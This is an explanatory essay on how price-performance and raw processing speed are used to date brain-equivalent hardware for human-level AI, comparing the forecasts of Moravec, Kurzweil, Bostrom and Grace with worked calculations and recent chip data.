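# Price-performance and raw processing speed as measures for forecasting human-level AI and brain emulation

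## What do price-performance and raw speed measure, and how does each become a date?

To predict from hardware trends when human-level artificial intelligence will arrive, a forecaster estimates how many operations per second a human brain performs, measures how quickly computers are improving, and calculates when a computer will match the brain. The same calculation is used for whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain from a scan of it. The calculation gives a date for brain-equivalent hardware, meaning hardware that performs as many operations per second as the forecaster attributes to a brain, but not for the software that either technology also needs.

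Forecasters have used two measures to track how computers improve. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Raw speed is the number of operations per second that a whole machine performs, regardless of cost, and is usually quoted for the largest machine of the day. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil asked when brain-equivalent hardware would be cheap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, began by asking when the fastest supercomputer would match the brain. Their dates can differ by decades even if all three use the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

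### Units

The usual unit today is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Training an AI system takes a certain total number of FLOP, while running a mind in real time takes a certain rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A teraFLOP/s is 10¹² operations per second, a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ and an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸.

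Older forecasts use other units. Moravec used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction may do arithmetic but may also just move a number or compare two of them. Kurzweil used calculations per second (cps), and Bostrom used "ops". These units are related, but measurements in them diverge over long periods. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey of historical price data, reports that the MIPS a dollar buys have grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, and the FLOP/s about every 7.7 years. Combining a brain estimate in one unit with a trend in the other therefore skews the forecast date.

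### One chip, several speeds

Storing each number in fewer bits of memory makes a chip's arithmetic faster and usually less accurate, as the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains. NVIDIA rates its Blackwell Ultra, the graphics processor (GPU) that AI companies now buy in GB300 systems, at 15 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the same chip reaches 5 petaFLOP/s. NVIDIA's published specification for a rack of 72 such chips works out to about 83 teraFLOP/s per chip at 32 bits and 1.4 teraFLOP/s at 64 bits. The 4-bit speed is more than ten thousand times the 64-bit speed.

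A chip's rated speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, so it has no single speed to compare with a brain's. Bostrom's estimate of the brain assumed about 5 bits per nerve signal, which if anything favors using the low-precision ratings, but the standard ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit arithmetic.

Where do such ratings come from? Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, all of them at NVIDIA, write out the calculation:

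peak speed = processing units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

The GB200, the immediate predecessor of the GB300, has 148 units that each perform 8,192 16-bit operations per cycle at 2.062 billion cycles per second, for a total of 2.5 petaFLOP/s.

Serial speed is how fast a machine completes steps that must follow one another, and of these three factors only a faster clock increases it. The GB200 can do about 1.2 million operations in parallel in each cycle, but when each step needs the result of the one before, nearly all of that capacity goes unused. Even at one step per cycle, the chip would finish about 2 billion steps a second, roughly a millionth of its rated speed. Adding a second chip would double the raw speed without increasing the serial speed.

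The largest machines get their speed the same way. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, has 13.79 million processor cores and a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s at 64-bit precision, according to *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), TOP500's announcement of its June supercomputer ranking. Each core runs at 1.55 billion cycles a second, slower than a GB200's clock.

LineShine still led the list in November 2026, but most new hardware now goes into AI data centers instead of traditional supercomputers, as Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data center at the equivalent of 1.5 million of NVIDIA's 2022 H100 chips. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, the site would have a raw speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, some 500 times LineShine's 64-bit peak. Which machine is the fastest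 therefore depends a good deal on the number format and on whether a data center counts as one machine.

Price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its price. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 chip sells for $38,000 to $49,000. At $43,000, a dollar buys about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at 4 bits, or 1.2 × 10¹¹ at 8 bits. Price-performance can grow much more slowly than chip speed. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times what NVIDIA's P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so Epoch AI calculates a gain of only about 37 times per dollar. The Institute for Progress argues that a buyer who can network chips together should care mainly about the gain per dollar, since buying more chips can make up for slower ones.

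### What Moore's law states

Many hardware forecasts cite Moore's law, which describes the number of components on a chip, not speed or, directly, price. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) looked at how many components a chip should have to make each one cheapest. That number was then about 50 and had been doubling every year, and Moore predicted it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

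Popular versions turned this into a law about processor speed. Bostrom's main text does so too, with a doubling every eighteen months. In a note, though, he concedes that it is unclear what exactly the law says. The doubling time had wandered between one year and two, and the number of transistors in a given area can stand in for speed only as long as the two rise together. He proposed keeping the name and changing the content, to exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. (This is arguably closer to Moore's own concern, which was cost.)

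In a postscript of August 2000, Bostrom gave a more practical reason. IBM was planning a supercomputer, Blue Gene, that would get its speed from massive parallelism rather than from dramatically faster processors. A forecaster who tracked only the speed of individual processors would miss most of that improvement. Bostrom wrote that the relevant measure for guessing when superintelligence will arrive is how much computing power a sum like $100 million can buy.

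Two recent chips illustrate his point about transistors. NVIDIA's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra each have 208 billion, but their speeds differ in ways that nobody could have predicted from the transistor count. At 4 bits, Blackwell Ultra is 50% faster, at 15 petaFLOP/s against 10. At 64 bits, it is about thirty times slower, at 1.25 teraFLOP/s against about 37. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) derives the 64-bit figures from NVIDIA's ratings of eight-chip servers.

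### From a trend to a date

To get a date from either measure, forecasters estimate the operations per second that a brain requires, extrapolate a hardware trend, and find the year in which the trend reaches that requirement.

Bostrom's paper applies this method. For an upper estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations per second. (The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, but the inputs are too rough to justify a second digit.) For a lower estimate, he used Moravec's 10¹⁴, which came from comparing the retina with robot-vision programs. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ takes six more doublings, which Bostrom dated to 2004 if speed doubled every twelve months and 2008 if it doubled every eighteen. Reaching 10¹⁷ takes sixteen doublings,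 which he dated to about 2015 at the faster rate and 2024 at the slower one.

He then added a qualification. These would be the best experimental machines in the world, and researchers working on general AI might wait up to another decade for hardware of that speed, depending on funding. The extra decade comes from a difference in budgets. The link between budgets and the two measures is an identity:

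attainable speed = budget × price-performance

Raw speed can rise because a dollar buys more computing or because someone spends more dollars. It can also stay flat while price-performance rises sharply, as Moravec described in a passage on the history of AI that Bostrom quotes. Researchers had access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Budgets fell about as fast as price-performance rose, so the machines stayed at around 1 MIPS for decades. More recently, both spending and price-performance have risen. Epoch AI's growth rates are 0.17 factors of ten a year for chip performance per dollar and 0.40 for the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. The difference of 0.23 comes from spending, which grows about 70% a year.

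The identity also yields a date for any budget. Let R be the speed a brain requires, B the budget, P today's price-performance and D the decade time, the number of years in which price-performance grows tenfold. After t years a dollar buys P × 10^(t/D), so the budget reaches the requirement when

B × P × 10^(t/D) = R, or t = D × log₁₀(R / (B × P))

Now let two forecasters assume different threshold budgets, a threshold budget being the sum that someone will spend on the hardware for one human-level mind. Subtract one date from the other, and R and P both drop out:

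gap in years = decade time × log₁₀(budget 1 / budget 2)

Growth figures are often given as doubling times, which must be converted to decade times for use in the formula. A tenfold increase takes log₂(10), or about 3.32, doublings, so the decade time is about 3.32 times the doubling time. A trend that doubles every eighteen months grows tenfold in about five years.

Suppose one forecaster predicts when a $100 million machine will match the brain's speed, and another when a $1,000 machine will. The budgets differ by a factor of 100,000, or five factors of ten, so the predicted dates differ by five decade times, where a decade time is how long price-performance takes to improve tenfold.

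| Growth per year | Doubling time | Decade time | Gap between $100 million and $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 1.2 years | 4 years | 20 years |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 29 years |
| 26% | 3.0 years | 10 years | 50 years |

All three rates have some basis in data. AI Impacts found that a tenfold improvement took about four years in the quarter century before 2015, but would take ten to sixteen years at the rate in data from about 2011 to 2017. The 49% is Epoch AI's figure for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025.

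The gap between the two forecasters' dates doesn't depend on their estimate of the brain's computing power. If both have underestimated it a thousandfold, both dates move later by three times the period hardware takes to improve tenfold, and the gap stays the same. Better neuroscience could show whether their dates are too early, but it couldn't bring them closer together. Slower hardware progress would widen the gap.

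The formula assumes that a dollar buys the same speed in a supercomputer as in a commodity computer (a mass-produced machine sold at retail), and that the decade time stays constant. Neither assumption is exactly true, but the formula still helps as a rough way to work out what forecasters leave implicit. At Bostrom's doubling times of twelve to eighteen months, his extra decade amounts to a factor of between 100 and 1,000. He cited a price of $94 million for a top machine, so he was in effect assuming that AI researchers would have roughly $90,000 to $900,000 to spend on hardware.

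### Peak speed, achieved speed and the price of an hour

The chip speeds above are peak ratings, which assume that every unit is busy in every cycle. Real programs fall short, often because units wait for data or instructions. Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs on a group of NVIDIA's own large clusters averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, while engineers consider 35–50% healthy. Reported figures can also be too high. One job's software overcounted the operations and reported 54%, but counters on the chips showed about 26%.

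How far a machine falls short of its peak speed depends on the task. LineShine reaches 2.198 exaFLOP/s, about 80% of its peak, on the test that decides its rank. On a second test, HPCG, which imitates the data-heavy patterns of real applications, it reaches 0.022 exaFLOP/s, or 0.8% of its peak. The speed ratio between two machines also depends on the task. Zand and colleagues ran a 64-bit physics calculation on both Blackwell chips and found that the newer one ran the calculation's main routine 16 times slower, about half the difference in their ratings. On one image-recognition network, the newer chip was 5.6 times slower, although its 16-bit rating is no lower.

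A forecaster can convert the gap between peak and sustained speed into years. A program that achieves 20% of peak needs hardware rated at five times the speed it must sustain. Five is about 0.7 factors of ten, so if hardware improves tenfold every 5.8 years, the gap adds about four years. If the achieved fraction stays constant, every date moves later by that amount and the slope of the trend doesn't change. Forecasts go wrong when they mix the two kinds of speed, for example by comparing a trend in peak ratings with the speed a program must sustain.

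The dollar side is similarly ambiguous. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, like most such series, counts the purchase price of the chip and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. It also leaves out the rest of the computer. Epoch AI cites a report that Apple paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each GB300 rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per chip, which is above Epoch's range for the chip alone.

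A user can also rent the machine. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyzes the chip industry, listed H100 rental prices of roughly $2.00 to $2.82 an hour in March 2026, while Epoch AI puts the 2025 purchase price at $26,000. At those rates, renting an H100 continuously costs as much as buying one after twelve to eighteen months. A budget of $1,000 would cover one twenty-sixth of the purchase price, or two to three weeks of rental.

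## How did Moravec and Kurzweil date human-level hardware by its price?

Moravec and Kurzweil both asked when $1,000, roughly the price of a personal computer, would buy hardware equivalent to the brain, and both expected this to happen in the 2020s. Their agreement is partly a coincidence. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's operations per second was about 200 times Moravec's, but he also expected computers to improve faster, and the two differences largely cancelled out.

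### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Bostrom's lower figure for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, comes from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec wrote vision programs for robots, so he knew roughly how many instructions a computer needs to find an edge in an image. The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does much the same job, so he used the comparison to estimate how much computing power matches a given amount of nerve tissue.

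The retina sends its results to the brain through about a million nerve fibers. Each fiber signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, so one image takes a million detections, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. That gives

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

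The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

That last multiplication is the shakiest step because it assumes that a cubic millimeter of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimeter of retina. Moravec counts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons would have given an estimate 100 times lower. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a short account of how his forecasts changed, Moravec (2004) says he had once scaled by neuron count and switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Their larger size is a reason to expect more computing per neuron, but it hardly shows that computing grows in proportion to volume.

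Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second also applies only to an AI that uses efficient programs to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Whole brain emulation would probably need more. The estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, and Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second.

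Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess processing was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, and took the closeness of the contest between Kasparov and Deep Blue as support for his figure.

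This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The one thirtieth is just Deep Blue's speed divided by the brain estimate. If the estimate from the retina had been a billion MIPS, the efficiency would have been one three-hundredth, which sounds about as plausible. At most, the match is evidence against brain estimates well below 3 million MIPS, since Kasparov couldn't have used more than his whole brain. Even that assumes he would need as many instructions as Deep Blue's brute-force search, and a cleverer program can play equally well with fewer.

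A brain-equivalent computer also needs enough memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, or 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes) in total. He observed that computers had always had about one megabyte per MIPS, so he expected computers that were fast enough to have enough memory too. But memory has its own price trend. According to a computer-architecture textbook cited in Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, the capacity of memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, then only doubled between 2006 and 2010.

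### Why $1,000?

The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and performed a few million MIPS, within a factor of 100 of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. He expected their successors a decade later to exceed it. A forecaster who tracked raw speed would have dated brain-equivalent hardware to 2008 or earlier.

Moravec set these machines aside because a $20 million supercomputer would yield only one artificial human, when real humans were already plentiful and inexpensive. Scientists also needed the supercomputers for physical simulations that nothing cheaper could run. He argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000." He didn't derive the $1,000 from wages or anything else, and other thresholds are defensible.

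By the formula for the gap between two budgets, this choice moves the date by 14 to 21 years. Going from $20 million to $1,000 is a factor of 20,000, or 4.3 factors of ten. Moravec reported that computer performance had doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, each tenfold improvement takes 5 years or 3.3 years. Counting from 2008, the $1,000 machine would arrive between 2022 and 2029. Moravec forecast that the hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s and in home computers before 2030.

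He had earlier assumed larger budgets, and by his 2004 account he lowered them each time he lost hope that someone would pay for a larger machine. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo program that would link a million microprocessors. By the late 1970s he was hoping for an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely to him, and he started plotting the falling cost of computing instead.

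| Forecast made | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Budget | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A few billion dollars | About 10 years later |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer-class machine | About 20 years later |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 2020s |

Moravec forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that, if the rate of improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. He also expected human equivalence in forty years, around 2028, which fits the date for the $1,000 computer rather than the $10 million one. The 2010 date, which is easy to misquote as his forecast for human-level AI, is when he thought a rich buyer could have the hardware.

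In 2004 he remembered the forecast slightly differently, as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. That is compatible with the book, which allowed about 20 years for the price to fall from $10 million to $1,000. At five years for each tenfold drop, a $10,000 machine would arrive around 2025.

Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold between 1988 and 1998, which by itself should have delayed the arrival of a $1,000 human-level machine by several years. He explains that the date stayed at about 2030 because data from the 1990s showed that computing costs had begun to fall faster.

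### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many experienced AI researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away because the field had achieved so little by the 1990s. Moravec argued that AI programs had had too little computing power to achieve more. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but shrinking budgets kept AI programs at about 1 MIPS, which he equated with the brain of an insect.

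Moravec attributed the shrinking budgets to politics and disappointing results. In the 1950s the few AI centers had the largest computers of the day. Early programs for reasoning and translation then fell short of their funders' expectations. The Soviet launch of Sputnik kept enough funding in place for medium-sized machines, but military support shrank as the Vietnam War ended, and laboratories worked with aging equipment for most of the 1970s. When funding recovered in the 1980s, more groups had to share it.

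By 1990, a low-end personal computer costing $1,000 delivered 1 MIPS, and researchers no longer had reason to buy cheaper machines. From then on, falling prices gave them faster ones, with 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec credited this growth with several successes, including programs that recognized speech and robots that drove across country. In 1996 a program called EQP, running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

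John McCarthy, Moravec's advisor and one of the founders of AI, disagreed that hardware was the bottleneck. He wrote that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec's best evidence against this view was chess, where programs did have access to the largest machines. Computer companies lent their best hardware because the matches brought them millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. IBM's full chess program played atrociously in 1958. Deep Blue beat the world champion 39 years later, when machines could explore ten million times as many move sequences.

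Chess suggests that a field with steadily growing hardware can make steady progress, but it is only one game, and Moravec also credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and careful tuning. The example also fits poorly with his $1,000 threshold, because it shows that companies will spend heavily on a machine mind if the publicity is good enough. Moravec noted that oil exploration and intelligence agencies were exceptions too, because the returns justified regular access to large computers.

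### Training in the factory

Moravec expected that a mind able to run on a $1,000 computer would be trained on a larger one. By the 1990s, programs that recognized speech or handwriting learned most of what they knew from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recognizer that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Such training took months or years, but every customer's copy of the finished program came already trained.

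Moravec expected robots to work the same way. Large computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of any computer that would fit in a robot, would process the training data. The manufacturer would then copy the result into huge numbers of robots with modest processors. If a robot's computer costs $1,000 and the factory pays the same price per operation, a factory computer 1,000 times as powerful costs $1 million.

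This changes the economics that led Moravec to reject supercomputers. Spending $20 million on a single artificial worker makes little sense when people cost less, but spending the same amount to train a program for a million robots adds $20 to the cost of each. Moravec's price threshold therefore applies to running a trained mind, and he left open what someone might spend on training.

### Kurzweil's curve

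Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, also asked when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing. He considered speed per unit cost the most appropriate measure of progress because it captures every kind of hardware improvement. Besides fitting more transistors on a chip, designers had found ways to start one instruction before the last had finished, run several at once, and keep frequently used data close to the processor.

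It also let him extend the trend further in both directions. He plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The series runs from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, but he thought three-dimensional circuits or another technology would continue the trend in computing per dollar, because new technologies had already taken over four times.

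Kurzweil dated human-level hardware by computations per dollar, so his forecast did not depend on his failed projection of processor clock speeds. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* projected clock speeds through 2016, based on an industry roadmap. Clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004, as Rieber shows, while computations per dollar kept rising.

Kurzweil's plot of 49 machines curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. Moravec's chart of MIPS per $1,000 also curved upward, and he too wrote that growth had been faster than exponential. Kurzweil went further and fitted a double exponential, a curve in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

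He justified the shape with a model of feedback. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), has the cleaner version. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the spending on computation. Then

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

In this model, computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), and knowledge grows faster when people have more computing to work with. If spending (N) is constant, W and V both grow exponentially. If N grows exponentially, so does the logarithm of W, which makes W's growth double exponential. The growth of price-performance speeds up because people keep spending more on computers.

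The 2001 essay gives the same account, but its algebra doesn't produce a double exponential. Its general formula for V raises a constant to a multiple of t, then raises the result to another multiple of t. The two exponents multiply, so the overall exponent grows only with t². The appendix corrects this with differential equations. It also shows how sensitive the model is to its assumptions. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square of existing knowledge, it reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil rejected that version because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite resources.

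### The formula and its dates

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the historical data is a true double exponential. With S as calculations per second (cps) per $1,000,

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 2000, the inner exponent is 1. The fraction 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, and 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion cps. For 2023, the inner exponent is 1.23. Raising 3.4 to that power gives about 4.505, and 6 × 4.505 − 11 = 16.03, so $1,000 buys 10^16.03, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ cps.

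| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He called this conservatively high. His estimate counts activity at every connection, whereas Moravec had estimated how much computing would do the same job as the brain.

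By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ cps late in 2023, and his essay lists 2023 as the year when that sum buys one human brain. He also wrote that personal computers would reach this level "by around 2020" and supercomputers by 2010. IBM expected to finish Blue Gene by 2005 with 10¹⁵ cps, a twentieth of the brain's speed, and the remaining factor of 20 takes a little over four doublings. The formula gives about 1.1 × 10¹² cps for $1,000 in 2010. At that price, a machine as fast as the brain would cost about $18 million, close to the $20 million that Moravec had thought too much for one artificial human.

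Kurzweil argued that even large errors in the brain estimate would move his dates by only a few years, which is true within his formula. Using Moravec's 10¹⁴ would bring the $1,000 date forward to 2016, and using 10¹⁹, the appendix's figure for simulating the details of every neuron and connection, would delay it to 2031. These estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, but the dates are only 15 years apart because each tenfold improvement takes only about three years. If each took ten years, the dates would be 50 years apart.

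Kurzweil also noted that his data for 2000 and later assume the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than calculations on an ordinary processor. He estimated that this saving brings the projected date forward by about six years. Without it, the formula would have to reach 2 × 10¹⁸, which it does around 2029 or 2030.

However, it is unclear how much the 2023 date depends on this saving. The formula has no separate term for it, and the formula's value for 2000 looks like an ordinary computer's. If Moravec's 500 MIPS of 1998 cost about $1,000, and the speed available at that price doubled every year, $1,000 would have bought 2,000 MIPS in 2000, close to the formula's 2,500 million calculations per second. A hundredfold saving that applied from 2000 on should have made the formula's value visibly higher.

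### From a $1,000 brain to 2045

*The Singularity Is Near* kept the formula and lowered its estimate of the brain's capacity to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Its appendix still gives 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy that capacity, while Fourmilab's review of the book reports the estimate as around 2020. Kurzweil expected the software to take longer. He thought scanning and modeling the brain would supply it by the end of the 2020s, and he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through written conversation.

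The book is better known for dating the Singularity to 2045. Kurzweil uses the term to mean a profound and disruptive expansion of human intelligence. He bases the date on the computing power that the whole world produces in a year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument from the book's text.

Kurzweil projected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ cps and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computation, so each year's production would come to at least 10²⁶ cps. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ cps each also come to 10²⁶ cps, so the world would be adding at least as much computing power every year as all human brains have. He didn't think this would be enough for the Singularity, which he put in the mid-2040s. By then, he calculated, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps, and a year's production would have a billion times the capacity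 of all human brains.

This calculation also multiplies a budget by price-performance, but here the budget is the whole world's spending. The date depends on the threshold, and AI Impacts finds no clear reason for the factor of a billion. It might serve as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should surely have happened, but Kurzweil doesn't explain in the book why matching all of humanity in the early 2030s wouldn't be disruptive too. AI Impacts also points out that he compares a year's output of new machines with the total stock of brains, though this error is probably small if computers last only a few years. A larger problem is that he argues software will improve quickly but doesn't work out whether it will be ready in time.

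The hardware figures don't fit together well either. Going from 10¹⁷ cps per $1,000 in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s requires nine tenfold improvements in 12 to 15 years, or a doubling about every five or six months. The appendix's formula gives a much higher figure for 2030, about 3 × 10¹⁸, but doesn't reach 10²⁶ until around 2049. For 2045, it puts a year's production of computing capacity at about 24 million times that of all human brains, well short of a billion.

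In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil replaced his earlier curve with "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, with price-performance doubling about every 16 months from 1939 to 2023. He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation, whereas his old formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023.

*The Singularity Is Nearer* also cuts the brain estimate to 10¹⁴ cps, Moravec's 1998 figure. That is 100 times less computing than the 2005 book required, which saves about nine years at a doubling every 16 months and more than offsets the slower hardware. Kurzweil kept both of his forecast dates, 2029 and 2045.

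### Do the data support a double exponential?

A curve that bends upward on a logarithmic chart shows that growth sped up at some point, but not that it will keep speeding up, because a single change from one steady rate to a faster one can look much the same.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested this directly in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They took long series for data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each measured with and without cost, and kept only the machines that set a new record. They fitted four curves to each of the six series: a simple exponential, two exponentials joined at a break, Kurzweil's double exponential, and a hyperbola, whose doubling time shrinks until it reaches zero at a finite date. They scored the curves for fit, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter.

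The simple exponential failed in all six cases, so Kurzweil was right that growth had accelerated over the long run. But his double exponential came third. The hyperbola scored better in four of the six cases, and the broken line scored better than the hyperbola in five. The differences were too small for a firm ranking, and Nagy and colleagues didn't rule out that Kurzweil's curve might still predict best. They warned that the curves lie close together where there are data and diverge widely afterward.

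Figures in Kurzweil's 2024 book allow a rough check of his double-exponential formula. He reports that a dollar bought 1.6 trillion times as much computing in about 2023 as in 1959. Combined with the 11,200-fold gain since 2005, this implies that computing per dollar doubled every 20 months before 2005 and every 16 months after. The formula predicts 18 months and 12 months for the same periods. The book's figures therefore show some acceleration, but less than the formula requires.

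Some people still defend Kurzweil's curve. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) adds a recent graphics processor, AMD's RX 7600, to his chart and finds it "essentially on-trend". The chip performed 21.4 teraFLOP/s and cost $270, or about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000. That is on the essay's own fitted curve, but more than 100 times below the value given by Kurzweil's published formula. One reader, a former chip designer, replied with a different calculation, in which price-performance improved 100-fold in the 6 years after 1997, but the next two 100-fold improvements took 9 and 11 years. By that calculation, growth has been slowing since about 2003.

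The essay attributes such slowdowns to S-curves, in which each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off until a new one takes over. On this view, a trend measured over a decade or two captures only one technology. That may be true, but it makes the double exponential very hard to refute, since any slowdown can count as the end of an S-curve. It also gives forecasters no way to predict when the next technology will arrive.

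The formula's accelerating growth affects distant forecasts more than near ones. If price-performance had kept improving at the formula's rate for 2000, tenfold every four years, the date when $1,000 buys the computing of a human brain would move from 2023 to 2027, using Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the brain. The date when $1,000 buys as much computing as all of humanity, which the 2005 book puts at 10²⁶ cps, would move from about 2049 to about 2066. Lowering the steady rate delays the brain date more than removing the acceleration does. According to AI Impacts, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008 that the MIPS a dollar buys grew tenfold every 5.6 years. Starting from the same point in 2000, that rate puts the $1,000 brain in 2038.

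## What price makes a machine mind affordable?

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast when brain-equivalent hardware would cost as little as a home computer. An employer would have reason to buy it earlier, as soon as it cost less than the wages of the people it could replace. Katja Grace raised this objection to Moravec in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (2015), written for the forecasting project AI Impacts. Using wages as the threshold moves the date 14 to 55 years earlier, depending on how fast hardware gets cheaper.

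### Sixteen cents an hour

Grace worked out what Moravec's threshold of $1,000 comes to per hour. A machine that lasts three years and does useful work for 40 hours a week works 6,240 hours, so

$1,000 / 6,240 hours = $0.16 per hour

A worker with human abilities can earn at least several hundred times that. Grace grants that working has other costs besides a brain, but not enough of them to close the gap. (Moravec was thinking of robots, which also need bodies. A $50,000 body would add $8 an hour, still well below most wages in rich countries, and it would make the difference between a $1,000 brain and a $10,000 one hard to notice.)

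The calculation can also start from the wage. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) assumes that people earn "very roughly" $100 an hour and that hardware lasts three years. If the machine works round the clock, it is worth

$100 × 24 hours × 365 days × 3 years = $2,628,000

or about $2.6 million. Grace had earlier used about $1 million, based on $50 an hour. Both figures depend on the machine never stopping, unlike the one in the 16-cent example. At 40 hours a week, a machine that replaces a $100-an-hour worker is worth only about $624,000, which is still 624 times Moravec's threshold.

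A hundred dollars an hour is generous for an average worker, but the forecast date isn't very sensitive to the wage. Halving the wage halves the budget, which delays the date by about 0.3 of the time hardware takes to improve tenfold. If that takes four years, the delay is a little over a year.

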